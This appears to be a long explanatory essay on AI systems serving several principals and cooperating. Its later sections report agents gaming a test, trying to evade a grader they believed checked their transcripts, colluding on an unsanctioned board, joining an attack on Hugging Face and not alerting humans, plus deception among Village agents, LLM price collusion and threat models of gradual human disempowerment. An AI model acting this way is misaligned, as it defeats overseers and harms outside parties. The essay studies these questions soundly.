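Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what happens when they don't. In their result, a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy looks better to one principal without looking worse to another, with each principal judging by its own beliefs. At every step, such a policy picks the action with the highest value of

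*apU* + *bqV*.

Here *a* and *b* are the starting weights of A and B, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities that A and B assigned in advance to what the AI has observed. *U* and *V* are the utilities that A and B each expect from the action, given their own beliefs. If A and B always assign the same probabilities, *p* and *q* are equal and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

Suppose again that the new canal works and the towns start with equal weights. A thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8, and B thinks it is 0.2. The reservoir is full either way, so rain doesn't change the scores in the table. If it rains, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the AI sends all the water to A. If it stays dry, the weights are reversed and B gets all the water.

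In effect, the towns have bet their water on the weather. Each expects to win with probability 0.8, so each values the deal at 8 and sharing at 7. An AI with fixed weights could not offer them this deal, because it would have no reason to do anything different when it rains. Critch and Russell's own example is a cake whose colour two people disagree about. Each expects 27 units of utility if the cake goes to whoever guesses the colour correctly, and 20 if they split it.

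The bets continue for as long as the AI runs. If the towns give the same forecasts every day and it rains three days in a row, A's weight rises to about 0.98. B's needs themselves then count for less, whereas a committee that learned to trust A's forecasts would still care equally about B's need for water.

The towns go on disagreeing even after each knows what the other believes. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people can't do this if they started from the same assumptions and their current opinions are common knowledge between them. But in an interview with Filan (2020), Critch called both conditions very unrealistic. People have different genes and cultures, and two people arguing about whether a lack of privacy causes distress may never find out that they mean different things by "distress".

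### Would the loser keep to the deal?

B is glad to sign before the weather is known. If it rains, B gets 0 under the agreement, but a court might still give it something worth 2. Critch and Russell say that bets of this kind could make agreements more attractive, provided the principals remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. The theorem doesn't guarantee that willingness, so B would have to give up its right to sue, post a deposit larger than what it could gain by leaving, or let the AI control the valves so that B couldn't take the water back.

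The towns could also make smaller bets. Suppose the better forecaster gets most of the water instead of all of it and scores 9, while the other town scores 3. Each town then values the deal at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. That is only slightly less than 8, and the loser has no reason to go to court for a score of 2 when it already has 3. If enforcement is weak, this seems clearly better than the supposedly optimal policy.

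Critch told Filan that he doesn't regard the theorem as advice. It describes what people would agree to if they cared only about reaching a deal, and he thinks this kind of cooperation trades off against fairness. If the idea ever caused great harm, he thinks it would most likely be because people adopted the formula when it looked excellent to all of them, and those with mistaken beliefs ended up very badly off. He would like principals to share information first. His 2017 paper suggests that a poorly informed principal might give up some of its weight in exchange for the other's information.

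### Choosing the weights

Treutlein points out that the theorem can't determine what the weights should be, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number leaves their preferences unchanged. If B scored the plans out of 100 and A still scored them out of 10, equal weights would send all the water to B, even though B's preferences hadn't changed.

The table avoids this by giving both towns the same scale. But suppose A needs the water for drinking and B wants it for golf courses. Both still score their best outcome as 10, so the scale counts a shortage of drinking water and a dry golf course as equally serious. To correct this, someone has to judge how much the water matters to A compared with B, which can't be worked out from the towns' choices between risky plans.

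Another approach is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It chooses the deal that maximises the product of the sides' gains, where each side's gain is measured against what it would get without a deal. If both towns can get 2 in court, sharing the water gives 5 × 5 = 25, while sending most of it to A gives 7 × 1 = 7. Scoring B's plans out of 100 instead of 10 would multiply every product by ten and leave the order unchanged, so this method does not require comparing the towns' utilities.

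It favors whoever would do best without a deal. Suppose the new canal is broken again and the towns must draw lots for the water. If each could get 2 in court, each gets a 50% chance. If B finds a better lawyer and could get 6 in court, B's chance rises to 70%, even if A needs the water more. A guarantee that nobody loses can also protect bad starting points. One participant in the forum discussion observed that a kidnapper would be worse off if his captive went free.

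### People who misreport what they want

So far, the AI has known each town's true scores. If it relies on what the towns tell it, B can gain by pretending to hate compromise. Suppose both towns have equal weights, and B claims that sharing is worth only 3 to it and that sending most of the water to A is worth 0. If A is honest, the plan that sends most of the water to B now has the highest total. B really values that plan at 9 and sharing at 7. If both towns exaggerate in the same way, sending everything to A and sending everything to B tie for the highest total, and a coin flip between them gives each town 5 on average.

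| | B is honest | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **A exaggerates** | 9, 3 | 5, 5 |

The towns were supposed to escape prisoner's dilemmas by sharing an AI, but they now face another one when they tell it what they want. Nash's method has a similar weakness, since B could claim that a court would give it 6 when it expects 2. Critch lists exaggerated fallback options and misreported beliefs among the problems that his framework leaves unsolved. An AI that learned from behaviour instead of reports might be harder to fool, but a town could still run its fountains all summer to look as if it needed more water.

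### Where Arrow's theorem applies

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is probably the best-known objection to combining preferences. It concerns procedures that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. According to the theorem, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
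- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

Arrow's theorem is compatible with Harsanyi's. Arrow's procedures receive only rankings, not how much anyone cares, and must work for any rankings people might have. Harsanyi's theorem starts from one fixed set of people and preferences, and its weights compare one person's utility with another's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that using richer information of this kind is the most promising way around Arrow's result.

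But the towns escape Arrow's theorem only if they have a real basis for comparing utilities. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 10 isn't enough. Suppose someone adds a plan that would flood B, which would score -30 on B's old scale. Flooding is now B's 0, so B's old scores of 0, 7 and 10 become 7.5, 9.25 and 10. B now seems almost indifferent between the original plans, so with equal weights the AI sends all the water to A. Adding a plan that nobody wanted changed the decision, which violates the third condition.

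### Language models and people who disagree

Developers already face a version of this problem when they train language models on human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to score answers so that the preferred ones usually score higher. The developers then train the model to produce answers that score highly. If the raters disagree, the program still scores every answer on a single scale.

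Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this method implicitly uses a voting rule called the *Borda count*, in which each rater gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. X averages 1.10 points and Y averages 1.45, so the model learns to prefer Y, although a majority prefers X to both alternatives. Y may be a sensible compromise, but X would have won if Z had not been an option.

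In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) instead learn separate scores for groups with different preferences and train the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In their experiments, this helped minorities without making the results worse for the majority. If the two towns' AI followed this rule, it would choose the coin flip for the water, worth 5 to each town on average, over giving either town everything. But if the coin landed on A, B would be the worst-off town with 0, and the rule would favor flipping again. The AI could accept the first result only if its instructions bound it to do so.

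People can also agree on rules before training starts. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the principles that had broad support. This gives the public a say in the objective, but principles that most people support may offer little help with the questions that divide them.

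### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a more ambitious proposal called *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where these wishes agreed. It would need much more agreement to steer people towards one particular future than to prevent something they would regret.

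In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man picks box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's sense, the man wants box B. Similarly, town B might be demanding water for a crop that it would abandon if it knew more about the soil. An AI with a merged utility function would serve the demand as it stands, while an AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would serve what the town would want after learning about the soil.

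Lying about one's current wishes should therefore achieve less under CEV, at least in theory. But B would find it very hard to check whether the AI had predicted B's considered wishes correctly. It is also unclear whether people's idealised wishes would agree on much. Where they didn't, the AI would still have to combine them. The forum essay proposes a weighted sum, which brings back the problem of choosing the weights. People may also reject a plan that serves only their idealised selves, and some may be able to shut the project down.

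Seth Baum argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that designers can't avoid making ethical decisions by telling an AI to follow society's views. They first have to decide whose views count, how to identify those views and how to combine them. Towns A and B, for instance, have to decide whether to give weight to a village downstream and to future residents. Putting the question to a vote would still require an earlier decision about who may vote. CEV has the same problem as a weighted sum, since someone has to choose whose wishes the AI extrapolates and how far.

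These early decisions matter more if nobody can revise them. A settlement made in ancient Athens might have given slaves and women no weight. Critch told Filan that he hopes people won't lock the future into an arrangement that shuts out large numbers of people or values. His and Russell's rule could shut people out by itself. A town whose weight has fallen to 0.02 can recover only by later predicting better than the other town. A town permanently loses all its weight if something happens that it had given a probability of zero.

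Letting the population change creates a different problem. The forum essay notes that if new people also get weights, everyone has a reason to create people who share their goals, or to change the people who don't. Yudkowsky addressed permanence by treating CEV as a first step that could replace itself if people's idealised wishes called for something else. The two towns could more simply let their agreement expire after ten years and negotiate new weights. But B would enter those talks with only what the AI had left it, which might be very little after ten years of rainy days.

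## Do AI agents develop forms of cooperation of their own?

The two towns chose their shared AI's goal, its weights and how long the arrangement would last. AI agents can also start cooperating without anyone arranging it. They might copy a human form of cooperation, adapt one or develop a new one, and their instructions, training data or users may largely shape the result.

Small experiments show that training affects whether AI agents cooperate. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *The AI Village* describes a test in which Google researchers used the donor game, where a player can give something up so that another player gains more. Claude cooperated with copies of itself, but the Gemini and OpenAI models of the time did not cooperate with theirs. In simulations cited in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), groups of hundreds or thousands of agents developed shared conventions and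 group-level biases. Conventions are an old form of cooperation, but no person chose the ones these agents settled on.

### Sellers that stop undercutting each other

Suppose two mills sell identical flour that costs them 300 a tonne to make, and their customers will buy 100 tonnes a month at any price up to 400. If both mills charge 400, each sells 50 tonnes and earns 5,000. A mill that drops its price to 399 takes every customer and earns 9,900 a month until the other responds. Undercutting brings in an extra 4,900 if the response takes a month, but less than 7 if the other mill's software responds within an hour, and a price war may then follow. Two pricing programs can therefore both do best by staying at 400, without exchanging any messages. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, and it long predates computers.

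*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs could learn to collude by themselves. Each program tried out prices, recorded the profit and gradually favoured the prices that had earned more. In simulated markets, prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually rose again. The programs had no information about cartels, so they can't have copied collusion from people. They learned it by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of rounds.

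Language models start with far more knowledge about pricing from their training data. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents running on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their prompts greatly affected how high the prices went. The University at Buffalo's *Robot teamups* (2025) announced research in which two AI assistants acted as companies selling the same product. The researchers avoided phrases like "you may cooperate" in the prompts, but the assistants still found that they could raise profits by cooperating.

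More recent models don't always do this. In *CoopEval*'s traveller's dilemma, the sellers lost most of the possible gain by undercutting each other, even when they met repeatedly.

Whether any of this carries over to real markets is disputed. Real sellers face changing costs, new competitors and rivals who use different software. A firm also can't afford to set bad prices for hundreds of thousands of rounds while its program learns. Language models weaken this objection because they can set plausible prices from the first day.

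The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that stations' profit margins rose after they appeared to adopt pricing software, but only where they had competitors. In markets with just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it, as one would expect if the software reduced competition. But the researchers had to infer when each station adopted the software from changes in its pricing, and the software was not a language model. Collusion between language models seems a real possibility, but its extent in actual markets is unknown.

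### The AI Village

Agents have also helped their rivals in a setting with real customers. The AI Village is a long-running public project in which models from several companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer and internet access. The staff set a new goal every few weeks. When the goal was to sell the most merchandise, all the model families helped each other while supposedly competing, according to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, written by the project's team in August 2026.

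Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a similar case in a contest to win the most computer games in a week. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When the team repeated the contest without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it tried, which suggests that the chat had changed what the agents did. Whether that counts as good cooperation depends on the principal, because the announcements raised the agents' scores but spoiled the contest that the staff had wanted to run.

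Between April and December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals in the Village, which now has 27 agents. Some agents appoint themselves leader, and the team finds that this habit doesn't correlate with how capable or well aligned a model is. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the bossiest and also has the highest detected rate of deceiving other agents. In January 2026, the goal was to elect a leader, but the GPT agents all ran an infrastructure team for the election instead.

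Leaders, teams and elections are all human forms of cooperation, and some came from the staff, who assigned the election and provided the group chat. At first, outsiders could also write in the chat, and people actively helped with the agents' early successes, such as raising $2,000 for charity. After the staff closed the chat to outsiders midway through the merchandise contest, the agents worked almost alone, though the Village's viewers were often their customers.

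The agents' own contribution is easier to see in how they decide what is true. OpenAI's o3 once invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents agreed that it existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents tend to treat agreement as evidence. When humans told them that a document they had been searching for didn't exist, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that praised the group for trusting its collective experience over "official pronouncements".

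Voting didn't fix this. For one goal, the agents built a video game together while secret saboteurs tried to slip in references to eggs, and the group could expel suspects. DeepSeek mistook bad indentation in GPT-5's code for a hidden egg message, and the agents voted GPT-5 out. They also expelled the agent Claude Code after a technical failure. An administrator explained what had happened, but they let the vote stand, and one agent recorded in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed platform problems. Agents were supposed to be suspicious under the game's rules, so this is weak evidence about how they would behave elsewhere. Still, a human committee would probably have reopened the vote after such an explanation.

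The agents write a lot for each other, including onboarding guides for agents that haven't arrived yet. Kozobarich found that they rarely point newcomers to these guides or return to their own records, so they relearn the same lessons. Tekofsky reports that in a few trials, one agent pursuing a Village goal alone was typically about as effective as the whole group.

These observations cover one group with a single copy of each model, and Tekofsky warns against generalising from them. An agent's habits may come from its accumulated memories rather than from the model.

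### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026, is far larger, but it is less certain who is acting on it. Agents write posts, comment and vote each other's contributions up or down, while humans can only watch. On 3 March 2026, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), the site had 2,852,409 registered agents, 1,772,183 posts and 12,125,773 comments. Agents outnumbered posts by more than a million, so at least that many agents had no posts.

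The layout closely follows Reddit, a discussion site for people, so the agents did not invent their forums or their reputation scores. Any new cooperation would have to appear in how the agents used these features. The best evidence that they influence one another is in *MoltNet* (2026), which tracked 148,000 agents over about a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of each community and enforced those norms on others. But they showed little emotional reciprocity, seldom engaged in real dialogue and often didn't match the personas they had declared.

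Following agents over time is a better test of whether they influence each other than comparing them at a single point. Two agents that write alike may have influenced each other, or they may just run on the same model with the same instructions. If they become more alike after joining a community, influence is more plausible. But the models were trained on huge amounts of human forum discussion, so an agent that joins a forum may write like a typical forum member even if the other agents haven't influenced it.

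Humans also shape the agents from outside Moltbook. Many of the agents use OpenClaw, open-source software that lets owners edit the files that set an agent's personality and rules. One standard file includes the instruction to "have opinions", so an agent that argues on Moltbook may be following a template. Owners can also tell an agent what to post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the platform as having no human users in the interaction loop, which matches the site's rules but leaves out the owners' influence. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) discusses "Crustafarianism", a mock religion about memory and identity that spread among the agents in the platform's early days. It concludes that public records alone can't show how much of such activity came from human prompting.

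*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether agents' posts on Moltbook amount to social interaction. The network is well connected overall, as human networks are, but it lacks sustained exchanges. Either the agents are producing a thin imitation of human online behaviour, or any social life they have takes a form very unlike conversation. The first seems more likely, because the agents' training data and the site's design would be enough to produce it. Moltbook is good evidence that agents can pick up and enforce norms at scale, but not that they can organise work together.

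### The message board of July 2026

Agents at OpenAI organised work together in July 2026 on a scale that nobody had intended. The company was testing models on difficult cybersecurity tasks, with tens of thousands of agents running at once, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed, using the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their private reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

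Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

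The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not reached in the intended way. They spent most of their later work trying to get around this check, and the attack grew out of that effort, mainly because agents hoped to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, the check did not exist, and any of the agents could have passed by submitting the correct answer. A whole group had acted on a false belief, as had happened with the Village's contact list.

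#### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent became a coordinator and issued roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. During the attack, other coordinators took over, and agents specialised in what they called "lanes".

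The table shows some of the practices that METR counted up to 13 July. The categories overlap, and the comparisons with human practices are rough.

| Practice | Messages | Nearest human practice |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to a particular agent | 24,778 | Letters |
| Using a mailbox | 19,504 | Office pigeonholes |
| Coordinating, including holds and vetoes | 3,810 | Project management |
| Signing a message cryptographically | 429 | Digital signatures |
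| Arranging a message to be sent after one's own run had ended | 351 | A letter left with a solicitor |

The mailboxes show how such a practice could spread. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the board too crowded, apparently had the same idea independently, and told others to leave replies in its inbox. About eight hours after that, a third agent looked at an inbox and deliberately copied the pattern, and its own inbox eventually held 124 entries. The agents obviously knew about mailboxes from their training data, but they worked out for themselves that the board needed them.

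Agents began signing their messages after one accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. At least 19 agents published keys that others could use to check their messages. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The least familiar features came from the agents' similarity to one another. They understood messages that seemed far too terse for an outsider to follow, perhaps because most ran on the same model and had similar tasks. Agents with identical tasks sought each other out and formed teams of "exact duplicates". Human managers can leave notes for their successors, but those successors aren't almost copies of them, already working on the same problem. Cooperation on the board was mostly prosaic by the definitions in the first section, with some nonprosaic elements made possible by this similarity.

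#### Sacrifice and disagreement

Some experiments could succeed only if an agent risked failing its own task. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents that had little budget left or believed the grader would reject them anyway. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another told it to honour its commitment, since it had nothing left to lose and the result could save hundreds. It seems to have given in, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment prepared to run it on itself, but removed the experiment minutes before finishing because it decided the danger to its score was too great.

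Agents also disagreed about who could change shared files. In one team, a file's owner stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate with a backup hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to it. The teammate looked up how long others had waited in an earlier case and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Other agents ignored holds or overwrote each other's work.

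Ethical objections rarely stopped agents from joining the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none did. The agents had no obvious way to do so, whereas the Village's agents have a helpdesk address in their instructions.

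#### Why they cooperated so readily

This contrasts sharply with the games described earlier, where recent models mostly defected unless a contract or repeated play made cooperation worthwhile. On the board, METR saw very little explicit trade and didn't notice agents free-riding. The agents may have cooperated partly because their interests overlapped. A general way to pass would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and an agent usually lost little by posting a discovery. But the copies of o3 that withheld information also had a common goal, so overlapping interests can't be the whole explanation.

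Training may account for some of the difference. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate how far this explains their behaviour. Agents had also been using unsanctioned boards in training since May. Once on the board, they may have treated other agents' requests as instructions. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*. Hugging Face already runs spaces where people can send their agents to collaborate through a shared board, and its chief executive told Fortune that he was "not so surprised" (*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026).

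The transcripts behind METR's account were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. The message counts are more reliable than the explanations of why a particular agent did something. It is also unclear how much the coordination achieved. Some experiments would have been impossible for one agent, but by 13 July the group had not found the general way around the scoring that it was looking for.

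Nobody had to design this cooperation, just as the economists didn't have to teach their pricing programs to collude, but the two cases differ in who benefits. When two mills' programs keep the price of flour at 400, the mills gain the extra 100 a tonne that their customers pay, so the programs still serve their principals. The agents on the board served each other. OpenAI was running them to measure what its models could do, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Their cooperation harmed both OpenAI and another company that had no part in the test.

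## Are existing institutions enough, and who should design new ones?

The agents on OpenAI's message board worked together in ways that OpenAI had not asked for. In a harder case, every AI system does roughly what its principal asks, through contracts, companies and markets that have served people for centuries, and people still end up badly off. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen, and the answer affects how urgently people need new institutions.

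### The production web

In the March 2021 forum post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells several versions of a story that ends in human extinction with no single culprit. "Multipolar" describes a world with many powerful AI systems instead of one.

Rival technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it manage their staff, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities start trading mostly with one another, because they close deals faster than other companies. Within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Critch calls this network of companies the *production web*.

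Few people object at first, because the companies sell excellent goods at very low prices. Human banks are too slow for the companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers seem to be doing very well. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

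In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that keeps going no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others carry on and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to.

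Competitive pressure to produce keeps the production web going. Critch sees two complementary ways to interrupt it. Developers could give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside. People could also reduce the pressure, partly by introducing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other.

### Would an aligned chief executive warn its board?

Christiano replied in the comments that the story works only if the AI systems are badly misaligned. An aligned company would automate and trade as efficiently as any other, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, and he could not see when it would stop doing so. If the company were heading for disaster, an aligned AI chief executive would discuss it with the board. If the danger were a war or a race between countries, aligned systems could help arrange treaties.

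Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost too little to put anyone at a serious disadvantage. Suppose most investors save 99% of their income, while one saves 95% and spends the rest on people. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, her share of it would have fallen by about half. The loss is smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved. Her wealth then grows by 10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900 times, so she keeps about 69% of her original share.

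Critch agreed that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but he was more worried about the early years. In his scenario, the AI chief executive and the board begin with regular check-ins, which keep the company close to what the board wants but also slow it down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The AI may give the warning Christiano was counting on, that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Like the car companies in the lane-change game, every board would like all the others to slow down too, but none will do it alone.

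Critch added that he treats alignment as a matter of degree, and that tiny shortfalls can add up. If a system preserves 99.99% of what people value at each of a million steps, and the losses compound, practically nothing remains. But this calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors, and a well-aligned system would presumably help to correct them.

Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but replied that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. An aligned system could act quickly and still hand over the company's resources when the board asked for them.

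Christiano and Critch agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both want better alignment and better cooperation, and Christiano accepts that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. They disagree about what makes human values hard to preserve under competition. Christiano thinks the main difficulty is aligning each system with its principal, and that competition would do little harm once people had solved that problem. Critch expects coordination to remain difficult even then.

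They also disagree about whether bargaining between AI systems is a new kind of problem. Christiano thinks reasonably aligned systems would face much the same coordination problems as people, so he generally sees more value in helping existing people and institutions coordinate than in specialised research on how AI systems interact. Critch thinks the problem is new in kind and that technical inventions can change how people cooperate, as smart contracts (agreements that a program carries out automatically) have begun to do. In effect, Christiano expects more from prosaic cooperation than Critch does.

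One participant suggested that the argument depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, a system that needed check-ins would be only slightly misaligned. But if each one took a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the system was never well aligned.

Another participant thought that governments would step in, because they already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction, and honest AI advisers would tell leaders that unregulated competition would kill them too. The participant had in mind the United States, its NATO allies and Japan, with a combined GDP of over $40 trillion, and China, with over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance of a race between two or more cultures that ends in extinction this century, compared with about 3% for a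 takeover by a single AI. A third participant pointed out that an honest adviser can be wrong. Leaders might trust a system with military decisions because it excels at other things, and it might sincerely recommend a hair-trigger threat.

These probabilities are all personal judgements. Christiano seems right about the end of the story, since it is hard to see why companies that still obeyed their shareholders would let those shareholders run out of drinking water. Critch's account of the beginning still seems right, because warning a board does little good if it already knows the risk and would lose too much by stopping alone.

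### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies mathematically whether alignment is enough. In a *delegation game*, each principal hands every decision to one agent, and the agents then play against each other. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car's payoff is 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road.

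| | Second car takes the motorway | Second car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes the beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the passengers value these outcomes exactly as their cars do. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 3 each. If one car took the beach road instead, the average would rise to 4, but that car's passenger would get only 2 and would want compensation. If the other passenger paid them 1.5, the two would end up with 3.5 and 4.5, so both would gain. Without such a deal, even perfectly aligned cars would get the passengers only 3 each.

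The loss can be much larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and rational agents can lose nearly everything there is to lose, even in a game with only one equilibrium. Suppose the two car companies get 100 each if both give way and 1 each if both push in. If only one pushes in, it gets 101 and the other gets 0. Each company gets 1 more by pushing in, whatever the other does, so both push in and get 1 each instead of 100.

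Similar interests don't prevent this either. Suppose two sellers each name a whole-number price from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower of the two prices. If the prices differ, the seller who named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. Both sellers much prefer high prices, so they want nearly the same thing. But each wants to name a price just below the other's, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

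The paper's main result limits how far the principals can fall short of their best possible average. If *L* is the shortfall, then in simplified notation

*L* ≤ *M* + *r*[*E* + (1 − *c*)*D*] + *R*.

*M* grows with the misalignment between the agents and their principals, and *E* is what the agents may lose through their own mistakes. *D* is the gap between the agents' best joint result and their worst equilibrium, and *c* is the share of that gap they close by cooperating. The factor *r* converts the agents' units into the principals'. *R* is zero if the agents give the principals' interests the right relative weights.

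In the two-road example, *M*, *E* and *R* are all 0, while *r* and *D* are both 1. The shortfall is therefore at most 1 − *c*. Better alignment can't reduce it, because *M* is already 0, but better cooperation can.

*R* again raises the question of how much weight to give each town, which the towns faced when they shared an AI. Separate agents that strike a deal also give some weight to each principal, even if nobody chose the weights. If their deals heavily favour one town, the average outcome for the two towns could be poor even when no other outcome would be better for both.

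The formula gives an upper bound on the loss, so poor cooperation removes the guarantee of a good result, though it doesn't always lead to a bad one. This supports Critch's claim that alignment alone is not enough. It doesn't show how large *D* is in a real economy, or how easily aligned agents could close the gap, which Christiano is more optimistic about.

Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games, 25 for each setting, and varied one factor at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better as alignment, individual skill or cooperation improved. Alignment mattered more than skill, which they attribute to how easy coordination is in games with only about ten outcomes. They also assume that principals can't act for themselves, so their model leaves out the check-ins that Critch and Christiano argued about.

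### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano asked why shareholders would lose control of their companies. But many people own few shares or none, and depend on their wages. Even a shareholder can be harmed by what a company does to raise its share price, for example if it pollutes the river next to her home.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI system sought power and each one followed its instructions. In its account, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's work, so governments and companies have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. AI that replaces people would weaken both forms of influence.

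In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI takes over most of the work, wages shrink, and people have less say over what the economy produces. Governments likewise need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. States that live mainly on oil revenue instead of taxes can give their citizens less attention. A state that lived on the profits of AI companies and was guarded by machines might do the same while still holding elections.

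The state could tax those companies and pay everyone an income. People could buy what they needed, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because it protects people's economic position by relying on their political position, which AI is also weakening. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving some people unable to afford necessities.

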